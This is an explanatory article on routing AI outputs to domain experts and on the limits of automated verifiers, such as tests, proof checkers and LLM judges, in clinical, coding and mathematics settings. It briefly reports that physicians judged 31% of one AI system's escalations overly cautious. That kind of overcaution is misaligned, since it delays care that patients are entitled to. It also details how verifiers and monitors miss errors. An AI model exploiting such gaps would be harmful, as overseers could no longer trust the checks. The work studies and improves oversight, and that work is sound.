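# Routing uncertain AI outputs to domain experts, and how much oversight automated verifiers can replace

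## How outputs, automated checks and expert reviewers fit together

Organisations now use AI models for work that used to need a qualified person, such as drafting letters to patients, renewing prescriptions, changing software and deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The models make mistakes, and the people who can recognise those mistakes are scarce and expensive. A common arrangement is therefore for a program to check every output, release those that look sound, and send the rest to a qualified person.

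An *automated verifier* is any program or model that judges another model's output without a person, such as a fixed rule, a software test, a proof checker or a second language model acting as judge. A *domain expert* is a person qualified in the subject of the output, such as a physician, a lawyer or the maintainer of a piece of software. The *router* is the part of the system that decides whether to release an output or send it to an expert, and which expert to send it to. The system's *coverage* is the share of outputs that the router releases without expert review. High coverage saves money, but it is harder to say how it affects the number of errors, or whether experts would still be needed if the verifier were good enough.

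### One letter, from draft to record

A general practitioner refers a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist. An ambient scribe, which records the consultation and turns the speech into documents, drafts the referral letter. The draft may give the wrong dose of a drug or leave out an allergy. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate (statements with no basis in the source) was 1.47% per sentence and the omission rate was 3.45%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 36% of thirty-sentence letters would contain at least one and about 18% would contain a serious one. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares are likely lower.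 Somebody has to define what counts as an error, and that choice can double or halve the share of letters counted as wrong.

The draft then goes to the verifier. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, describe one for notes drafted from doctor–patient conversations. It has four parts, all run by a language model:

- one splits the note into single claims and tests whether the transcript supports each;
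- one looks for missing symptoms, medications and other key facts;
- one checks that the sections of the note are consistent with each other;
- one grades every unsupported claim by kind and severity.

A note passes if no more than 10% of its claims are fabrications or suspected fabrications, it contains at least 90% of the key facts, its consistency score is at least 0.60, and none of its unsupported claims is critical. So a note of thirty claims could contain three non-critical fabrications and still pass. The test can also be too strict. Only 32.4% of the reference notes that came with the test conversations passed, mostly because they were less exhaustive than the completeness rule requires. Fatehi and colleagues say that a pass certifies conformity with their rubric and that no clinician adjudicated the results.

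The *verifier miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier passes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags.

The router acts on the verdict. In Fatehi and colleagues' system, it accepts the note, sends it back to the model with a list of faults, or rejects it after a third failed attempt. Of 250 notes written by a small model, it kept 188 and passed the other 62 cases to a larger model. The conversations were synthetic and no physician took part. A hospital could send such cases to a doctor instead. Handing a case from the model to a person is called *deferral*. Automatic repair can also introduce errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) traces 35% of the genuine errors in a pipeline's final answers to the correction step.

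Some verifiers return a grade instead of a pass or fail. The verifier in *MedVAL* (2025) assigns medical text to one of four risk levels, which lets the router treat a doubtful letter differently from a dangerous one. Other verifiers give a confidence score. A router can rely on that score only if the verifier has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95% of the letters marked 95% certain should be correct.

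Suppose the verifier finds no support in the transcript for a dose of bisoprolol, and the letter goes into the practitioner's review queue. A warning alone would force her to repeat the search. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book on systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) lists what an escalation must include: a named owner of the decision, the evidence behind the flag, the decisions that person can make, what is paused in the meantime, and what lets it resume. Here, the practitioner sees the sentence beside the relevant passage of the transcript, and the letter does not leave the practice until she acts. She can correct or discard it. The *reviewer catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs shown to an expert that the expert corrects or rejects.

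Reviewers must be able to stop an action by rejecting it. An audit of Jarmak's own approval queue found that some scripts continued without approval whenever a required component was missing, so the system could report that a human had checked an action when no one had.

The last step is to record the draft, the verifier's verdict and version, the route, what the expert changed, and anything that came to light later. Jarmak warns against logging only the actions that went ahead, because leaving out rejected and abandoned proposals makes the system look better than it is. Without a full record, nobody can compute any of the rates defined above.

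### When experts look, and at what

Experts can look at a letter before it goes out or after. They can also watch the system as a whole. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions under a temporary waiver from the state of Utah, has agreed to do all of these in stages. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients the prescriptions go out first and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that they look at 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the pilot, describes the second stage as a 10% sample instead.)

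Review before release can stop an error from reaching the patient. If a physician finds a bad renewal a week after release, the patient may already have taken the tablets, so the review can only limit the damage. But reviewing after release doesn't delay the patient's renewal, and it shows how the system performs when no one checks its outputs first. A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions under similar terms, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its monthly sample to be random. This makes it an *audit sample*, a random selection of released outputs that experts check to estimate the remaining error rate.

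Monitoring tracks totals and trends. Doctronic reports monthly on approvals, denials, complaints and how often physicians agree with the AI. Such figures can reveal *distribution shift*, a change in the cases a system handles from those it was tested on. For example, an AI scribe tested in one region may encounter unfamiliar accents in another, and a rise in its error rate would not be visible from any single letter.

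*Per-case review* is an expert's check of one output. *Expert governance* is experts' authority over the whole arrangement: defining what counts as an error, setting cut-offs, auditing, approving changes and stopping the system. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* assigns both kinds of work. Users must review and approve each output before anything further happens to it, so no output skips review and coverage is zero. The organisation appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, keeps a log of hazards and a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough for its use), audits the documentation, and collects monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A practitioner who corrects a dose protects one patient, but only someone with authority over the system can require review of every letter about heart drugs.

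Utah's refill pilot shows the difference between reviewing individual cases and governing the whole system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several medications, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list of eligible drugs after safety concerns. That decision covered every future patient on those drugs, regardless of what a physician might have thought of any single request. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that in phase one a licensed physician reviews every refill, which addressed the handling of individual cases but not the board's concern about the system. Physicians could refuse any refill, but the board could only recommend stopping the programme, since the agreement's termination clause gives that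 power to the state office and the company. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board. The pilot had governance from the start, but how much of it was by experts is debatable.

### Ten thousand outputs

In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 letters, of which 500 are wrong. The verifier misses 20% of the wrong letters, so 100 go out unreviewed and 400 go to experts. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 correct letters, which adds 950. Experts therefore review 1,350 letters, and coverage, the share sent without review, is 86.5%. The experts catch 280 (70%) of the 400 wrong letters they see and miss 120. Adding the 100 that the verifier missed leaves 220 wrong letters undetected.

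| Arrangement | Expert reviews | Errors released unseen | Errors that slip past reviewers | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Verifier and router | 1,350 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

In general, suppose a share *p* of *N* outputs is wrong, the verifier misses a share *m* of the errors and flags a share *f* of the correct outputs, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they see. The queue then holds *N*[*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*] cases. Routing leaves *Np*[1 − *c*(1 − *m*)] errors, and full review leaves *Np*(1 − *c*). The difference, *Npmc*, is the number of errors that the verifier passed and a reviewer would have caught, here 500 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 70.

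Most of the surviving errors in the example, 120 of 220, are in letters that an expert approved. About 9% of the reviewed letters are still wrong, against 1.2% of the unread ones, because the verifier concentrated the errors in the review queue and the reviewers removed only some of them. A perfect verifier with the same reviewers would still leave 150 errors, and perfect reviewers with the same verifier would leave 100.

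Halving the verifier's miss rate reduces the remaining errors from 220 to 185 and lengthens the experts' queue slightly, to 1,400. Halving the reviewers' misses, so that they catch 85%, reduces the errors to 160 without changing the queue. Halving the false-alarm rate shortens the queue to 875 but doesn't reduce the errors.

These results assume that the catch rate is the same whether experts read 1,350 letters or 10,000, which may well be wrong. If the lighter load raised the rate from 70% to 87.5%, routing would leave 150 errors, as many as full review at 70%. The rate could also fall, for instance because reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop reading closely. The example also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct letters, and that the errors the verifier misses are no harder for a person to spot than the ones it flags.

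Reports on real deployments seldom give these rates directly, and the figures they do give are easy to mistake for them. Legion must show more than 98% agreement between its AI and physicians over the first 250 requests, but an error that both miss counts as agreement. If reviewers in the example read all 10,000 letters and objected only to the 350 errors they caught, agreement would be 96.5%, although only 95% of the letters were correct.

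The share of correct outputs that get flagged is also easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. The verifier in the example flags only 10% of correct letters, but 70% of its flags are false because correct letters far outnumber wrong ones. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians working for Doctronic judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations in the company's pilot overly cautious. That figure is a share of escalations, so the share of sound requests that the system delayed can't be calculated from it alone.

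Expert time depends on how long each letter takes to review as well as how many letters are in the queue. At five minutes a letter, reviewing all 10,000 takes 833 hours and reviewing the routed queue takes 113. But the router picks out the doubtful letters, which take longer. If each takes fifteen minutes, the queue takes 338 hours, and the saving drops from 87% to about 60%. Better drafts do not necessarily save time. In a pilot that *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes, three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They saved no time, because they remained responsible for the contents and had to check everything. The automated checks themselves are cheap by comparison. Fatehi and colleagues put the whole cost of their routed pipeline, nearly all of it verification, at about 20 cents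 a note.

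## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Automated checks are cheap enough that an organisation can run several on every output. Whether it can then skip expert review depends on what a pass establishes. Every verifier compares the output with a *specification* that people or programs have set down, such as a list of required fields, a set of tests or a scoring guide. A pass is evidence that the output meets the specification, and the *specification gap* is the difference between meeting it and being right. For example, a referral letter can have every required section and still name the wrong drug.

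Rule checks, software tests and proof checkers settle narrow questions exactly. Comparison with a source document and judgement by a language model can handle free text, but their results are estimates.

| Verifier | What goes in | What a pass establishes | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or rule check | The output and a list of rules | The output obeys the listed rules | Wrong values in the right form, and anything no rule covers |
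| Software test | A program, chosen inputs and expected results | The program gives those results on those inputs | Faults on other inputs, and code that works but is hard to maintain |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The statement follows from its assumptions and the axioms | A statement that differs from the one intended |
| Source comparison | The output and the document behind it | The claims have support in the document | Errors in the document, and small changes of meaning |
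| Language model as judge | The output, instructions and any evidence supplied | This model, with this prompt, accepted the output | Whatever the model misjudges or lacks the evidence to detect |

### Format and rule checks

A rule check tests an output, or its input, against conditions someone has written out. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes such a check in HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. Before the language model may describe the damage, the program requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the input contains a safety-critical term, the program also requires a failure mode and a risk category.

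In 100 test runs, HAIMEDA's input rules caught every missing item. They can do this because a serial number is either present or missing, but no rule about required fields can show whether the engineer copied it correctly from the device. The rules also depend on somebody knowing what a sound report needs, and HAIMEDA's requirements came partly from an expert in the field.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the program passes, it behaves correctly on that input. It may still fail on others, or be so badly written that the software's maintainers would reject it.

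Code can pass automated tests and still not be ready to merge into a project. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the original developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches (proposed changes to the code), including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the central function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. But four patches are a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

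METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It used patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions with tests. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were written by humans.

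The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Expert judgement is therefore a noisy standard, and METR scaled the AI results to allow for this. Even after scaling, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without scaling, the merge rates were between a third and a half of the test pass rates. Some rejected patches only broke the project's conventions, while others damaged unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. An organisation that cares only whether the code works would count fewer of the rejected patches as errors than the maintainers did.

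The agents were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and the newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. The result is more reliable as a finding about tests, because all 265 patches passed them, including those that maintainers didn't want.

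Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, since OpenAI picked the ones where models did badly. The research group Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

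OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which deals mainly with a different coding benchmark, explains how such tests arise. Developers write them to confirm one particular change, so they can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message when the task never mentioned one.

METR found much less evidence than OpenAI did that tests reject good code. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that reject working code, and a maintainer may refuse working code for other reasons.

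### Proof checkers

Unlike a test, which covers only chosen inputs, a proof covers every case of its statement. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step mechanically. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions and Lean's axioms. No other verifier gives so strong a guarantee, but it applies only to the formal statement, which has to be translated from ordinary mathematics. Translation by AI, or *autoformalization*, can change a sign, an index or the range of a variable and still produce a provable statement.

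In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe their ongoing translation of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work of the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. Of its 8,833 numbered equations, they have stated 1,326 in Lean and have complete proofs of 1,142. Only 641 have passed the checks that the Lean statement matches the source. At least 501 equations therefore have a valid proof in Lean of a statement that has not been confirmed to match the source.

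One Lean translation concerned the points where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. The source lists these points by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase, which is impossible for a list that includes them all. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted the proof, although it established nothing about the Fresnel integral. Language models that compared the Lean statement with the source also accepted it.

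Mei and Douglas combine three checks to catch such errors:

- The semantic check has a language model compare the Lean statement with the source. A second model translates the Lean back into English, without access to the comments in the code, and a judge compares that version with the source as well.
- The numerical check computes both sides of an equation at sample points.
- The vacuity check looks for empty theorems, for instance by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing whether the proof still works. This is how they found the Fresnel error.

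An objection from any check blocks automatic approval. Mei and Douglas compared this arrangement with several alternatives, including GPT-5.5 as a single judge, on three sets of labelled translations. Their main measure is the *accepted-error rate*, the share of accepted statements that are wrong. Unlike the verifier miss rate, it also depends on how common errors are. In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, the miss rate was 20% and the accepted-error rate 1.2%.

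| Test set | Verifier | Wrong statements accepted | Accepted-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF (their own) | GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| FLMF (their own) | Three checks | 5 of 289 | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation | GPT-5.5 | 10 of 106 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Beyond Compilation | Three checks | 3 of 106 | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 | 26 of 204 | 14.8% | 8.0% |
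| ProofNet | Three checks | 14 of 204 | 9.2% | 14.7% |

The three checks let through fewer errors on every set but flagged many more correct statements. The first set probably makes them look better than they are, since it comes from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed the method. Labelling errors account for some of the apparent false alarms. When experts reviewed the flagged statements that Beyond Compilation had labelled as correct, they found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms.

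Many of those defects were in the original mathematics. One entry is a faithful Lean translation of a false theorem. According to the theorem, for any function *f* that is complex-differentiable on and around the unit disk, with *f*(0) not zero, there is a single constant *C* such that a certain sum built from the first *m* derivatives of *f* stays within *C*|*z*|^(*m*+1) of 1. The numerical check used *f*(*z*) = *e*^*z* with *m* = 1. The sum is then 1 + *z*, which differs from 1 by |*z*|, so the theorem requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², or *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|. As *z* approaches zero, 1/|*z*| grows without limit, so no constant is large enough.

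The project's AI agents can correct a wrong sign or add a missing assumption in a statement, which then goes through the checks again. But if the source contains a misprint, the corrected theorem will not match it and will keep failing the checks. Only a human expert may then mark the theorem as verified, after careful review. Mei and Douglas also rely on people to choose between conventions for a definition and to supply conditions that the source implies but does not state. Lean cannot help with these decisions because they determine what it checks.

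### Comparison with a source document

Most text can't be checked against a formal statement, but much of it is supposed to agree with a document. A verifier can then check whether the document supports each claim, as the verifier in the previous section checks doctors' notes against the transcript. This check can't catch errors in the source itself, so if a patient misremembers a dose and the note repeats it, the note passes.

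HAIMEDA matches dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, after allowing for format, so that 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. For ordinary sentences, it computes how similar the draft is to the source. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested the system by planting errors in reports. It missed 17% of the false dates, numbers and identifiers, 28% of the invented statements, and 35% of the statements they had removed. A plausible invention can be very close in wording to a true sentence, and an omission leaves no text to compare. Errors that the model makes on its own may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

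A sworn expert witness who had worked with the developers throughout then wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. The reports took 30% less time with the system. Writing time fell by half and research time by a third, but final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person who had helped to shape the system can only suggest what others would experience. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test whether the expert accepted errors too readily or measure what each component contributed.

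The comparison also depends on the verifier having the right document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A language model that checked the reply without the passages found no fault in three attempts. With the passages, it flagged the reply because one quoted a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

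Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a public set of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the cheapest judge with the source beat the best judge without it. In a related experiment, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors found with the full source. But even a score of 0.795 means an error rate of about 20%, averaged across faulty and sound items. The work also comes from a company that reports that most of its quantitative predictions failed.

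A judge that lacks the necessary evidence can make a system's output worse if the system revises it on the judge's advice. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that met 84% of their requirements. The revised answers met 70% when the model received feedback from a judge that had no access to the task, and 87% when the model was only told to revise.

### Language models as judges

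No test, proof or source document can settle whether a letter is tactful or a contract clause is too risky. An organisation can use a second language model to judge questions like these. The model can assess almost anything and can abstain when unsure, but its approval shows only that one model accepted the output under one set of instructions.

Irrelevant features of an output can change an AI judge's verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. In one experiment, each judge picked the better of two answers, then picked again with the order reversed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its choices, and the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Harmless padding added to an answer also influenced the judges, the smallest Qwen3 model much more than the MiniMax models. More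 accurate judges were less biased, but none was free of bias. The study did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For a router, the more serious bias is leniency. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports cases from several months of running judges on contracts and computer code. One program repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it and would crash under sustained load. The judge praised its style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge described its error handling as defensive. Judges were also wrong about which faults mattered. When a contract clause had an unlawful 36-month term and a stray semicolon, one judge marked an AI reviewer down for flagging the term rather than the semicolon.

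These are selected cases from a single author, so they can't establish how often judges go wrong. Wahi also measured one remedy, which was to have the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. This raised exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9% across 54 code repositories. However, 39 of the 54 reference scores came from a model calibrated on experts' scores, so the gain only partly reflects closer agreement with people.

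Judging is harder still when the output is a series of actions. A *computer-use agent* operates websites for a person, for example to book a table, and the evidence of failure may be in one screenshot among hundreds. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two existing verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with its own, the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier first writes criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each one. It also searches separately for unwanted side effects, such as buying a warranty the user didn't request, because no list of criteria can anticipate every error.

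People labelled each of 140 attempts from one benchmark and 106 from another as a success or a failure. In the table, failed attempts count as wrong outputs and successful ones as correct.

| Verifier and model | Miss rate, 140 attempts | Miss rate, 106 attempts | False-alarm rate, 140 attempts | False-alarm rate, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
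| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

A stronger model greatly lowered the older verifiers' miss rates but also caused more false alarms. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, though it still rejected almost a third of the successful attempts. Its 8% figure is a better guide to future performance than its 1% figure, which comes from the 140 attempts that the team labelled in-house and used to develop the verifier.

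Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the 106 attempts, Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the annotators. But the annotators judged each attempt twice, before and after reading the verifier's verdict. The verifier's κ was only 0.39 with their first judgements and 0.63 with their second. Nearly all the judgements that changed went from success to failure, after the verifier had identified a fault that the annotator had missed. Some of the increase therefore comes from annotators correcting real errors, but some may come from deference to the verifier, and the experiment can't separate the two.

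The team also tested whether an AI agent could design the verifier. A human expert had taken three weeks and 32 experiments to design one. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, received the expert's design principles and program code but had to write about 2,000 lines of instructions from scratch. It could score each version against the human labels. In about a day it reached a κ of roughly 0.55, compared with roughly 0.7 for the expert. Rosset and colleagues call this 70% of expert quality, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of 0.7. The agent made small, cautious changes and missed the structural ideas that had helped most. When it started from the expert's finished version, the agent improved it, but in both trials people had already decided what counted as success.

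### When checkers share their errors

Adding a second verifier helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that two verifiers each miss 20% of the wrong letters, or 100 of the 500 in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80 of the 100 letters that the first missed, and 20 (4% of the 500) get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the letters that the first missed, it catches only 20 of them, and 80 (16%) get past both.

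If each verifier misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share of errors that both miss is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). The correlation is 0 if the verifiers miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. In the 16% case it is 0.75.

A second verifier also adds false alarms. If each verifier independently flags 10% of the correct letters, and experts review whatever either one flags, the share of correct letters sent to experts rises from 10% to 19%. With the correlated misses above, experts would review 2,225 letters instead of 1,350, and 20 of the additional 875 would be wrong.

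Measured correlations between language-model verdicts can be that high or higher. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge the same question several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. These figures come from choices between two answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often verifiers miss the same faulty letter. If they carried over, two verifiers that each miss 20% of faulty letters would both miss about 15% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 19% at 0.95.

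Correlation between judges also weakens majority voting. If three judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use gives 80.5%, so the two extra judges add only half a percentage point. In their experiments, the model typically predicted jury accuracy to within one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

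Using different models only partly solves this problem. In the same study, juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and two specialised verifiers all missed the errors in both the contradictory Fresnel theorem and the false theorem about sums. Mei and Douglas chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases show that models from different companies can miss the same error, but not how often this happens.

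A second verifier has a better chance of finding new errors if it uses different evidence or a different tool. For example, calculating both sides of an equation can expose a false theorem that a model finds plausible, because the model's judgment does not affect the arithmetic. Of the 61 defects in statements that Beyond Compilation had labelled correct, the semantic check found 27, and the numerical and vacuity checks found the other 34. Most of the 61 were errors in the source, which a comparison between source and translation is not designed to find.

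The benefit of a second tool depends on whether it applies. Mei and Douglas also examined RLM25, a set of 617 statements from research-level mathematics, and confirmed 205 defects. The semantic check found all of them. The numerical check flagged only 12 statements, and four of those flags were false alarms caused by faults in the checker. Kumar and colleagues offer more limited support for using better evidence, since they measured how accurate judges became when given the source, but not whether different judges' errors became less alike.

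Verifiers that use different models, evidence and tools can still follow the same specification. If the scoring guide for referral letters doesn't mention allergies, every verifier that follows it can pass a letter that leaves out a patient's allergy, and their agreement won't reveal the omission. Someone who knows what a cardiologist needs from the letter has to notice the omission and change the guide.

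## Estimating which outputs are likely to be wrong

A verifier's verdict divides outputs into two groups, but when expert time is limited, a router also has to rank outputs by how much they need expert review. This requires a *confidence signal*, a number that should be higher when an output is more likely to be right. An organisation can derive this number from the model's own probabilities, prompt the model to state it, compare several answers, use other models, or learn it from past mistakes.

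### Where confidence signals come from

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which takes almost no extra computation if the supplier discloses them. Longer answers score lower because each new token multiplies the total by a number below one, so developers often use an average per token instead. Differences in wording are harder to correct for because, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, many sentences can have the same meaning. "Take 5 mg daily" and "one 5 mg tablet each morning" split the probability, so each can score low even if the model gives almost no probability to any other dose. On medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that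 the probability of the whole answer could rank answers worse than chance. It did especially badly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that wrote long explanations.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, say from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the result depends heavily on how you ask. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five small Qwen2.5 models express confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. Rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. The models stated a confidence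 of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed on 27% of those.

A router can also have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure the share of answers that match the most common one. With free text, the program first has to decide which answers match. *Semantic entropy* does this in three steps:

- The model writes several answers to the same question.
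- A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
- The program takes the share *p* of answers in each group and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero if all the answers mean the same and grows as they scatter.

If seven of ten drafts give a dose of 5 mg and the other three give 10 mg, the agreement is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is 0.61. If the other three each give a different dose, the agreement is still 0.7 but the entropy rises to 0.94. Sampling several answers takes much more computation than generating one. For models that handle images as well as text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports six times as much with five samples and eleven times as much with ten.

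A second model can help detect errors by answering the same question or by computing the probability of each token in the existing answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested the latter method, which takes less compute, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In 12 of 15 pairs of models, the second model's token probabilities predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

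Finally, an organisation can train a separate *error predictor* on past outputs, but people must first mark those outputs right or wrong. The predictor can take any of the other signals as inputs. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes one that learned from the answers of many models and predicted correctness better than the stated confidence of much larger models did.

### Calibration and ranking

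Calibration is one of two qualities of a signal that matter to a router. *Expected calibration error* measures it by sorting outputs into groups of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 letters have a confidence of about 90% and 80 of them are right, the gap for that group is about 10 percentage points.

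The other quality is ranking. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A *risk-coverage curve* shows how useful the ranking is in practice. It plots the error rate among released outputs against coverage, the share of outputs released, when the most confident outputs are released first.

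In an invented example, two signals score the same ten letters, and letters 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. Both signals use the same ten scores, so each has an average confidence of 0.70, which matches the 70% of letters that are correct.

| Confidence | Signal X | Signal Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Letter 1 | Letter 4 |
| 0.90 | Letter 2 | Letter 1 |
| 0.85 | Letter 3 | Letter 6 (wrong) |
| 0.80 | Letter 4 | Letter 7 |
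| 0.75 | Letter 5 | Letter 10 (wrong) |
| 0.70 | Letter 6 (wrong) | Letter 2 |
| 0.65 | Letter 7 | Letter 8 |
| 0.55 | Letter 8 | Letter 3 |
| 0.45 | Letter 9 (wrong) | Letter 9 (wrong) |
| 0.40 | Letter 10 (wrong) | Letter 5 |

If the router releases the five letters with the highest confidence scores, it releases no errors with signal X and two with signal Y. At 80% coverage, it releases one error with X and two with Y. Of the 21 possible pairs of a correct letter and a wrong one, X scores the correct letter higher in 19, an AUROC of 0.90. Y does so in 11, an AUROC of 0.52, which is barely better than chance.

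If 70% of outputs were right, a signal that gave every output 0.70 would have no calibration error but would be useless for routing. Something close to this happened in Ghosh and colleagues' study of 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037 after adjustment, compared with 0.070 for agreement among answers. But agreement had about twice the resolution, a measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the average accuracy.

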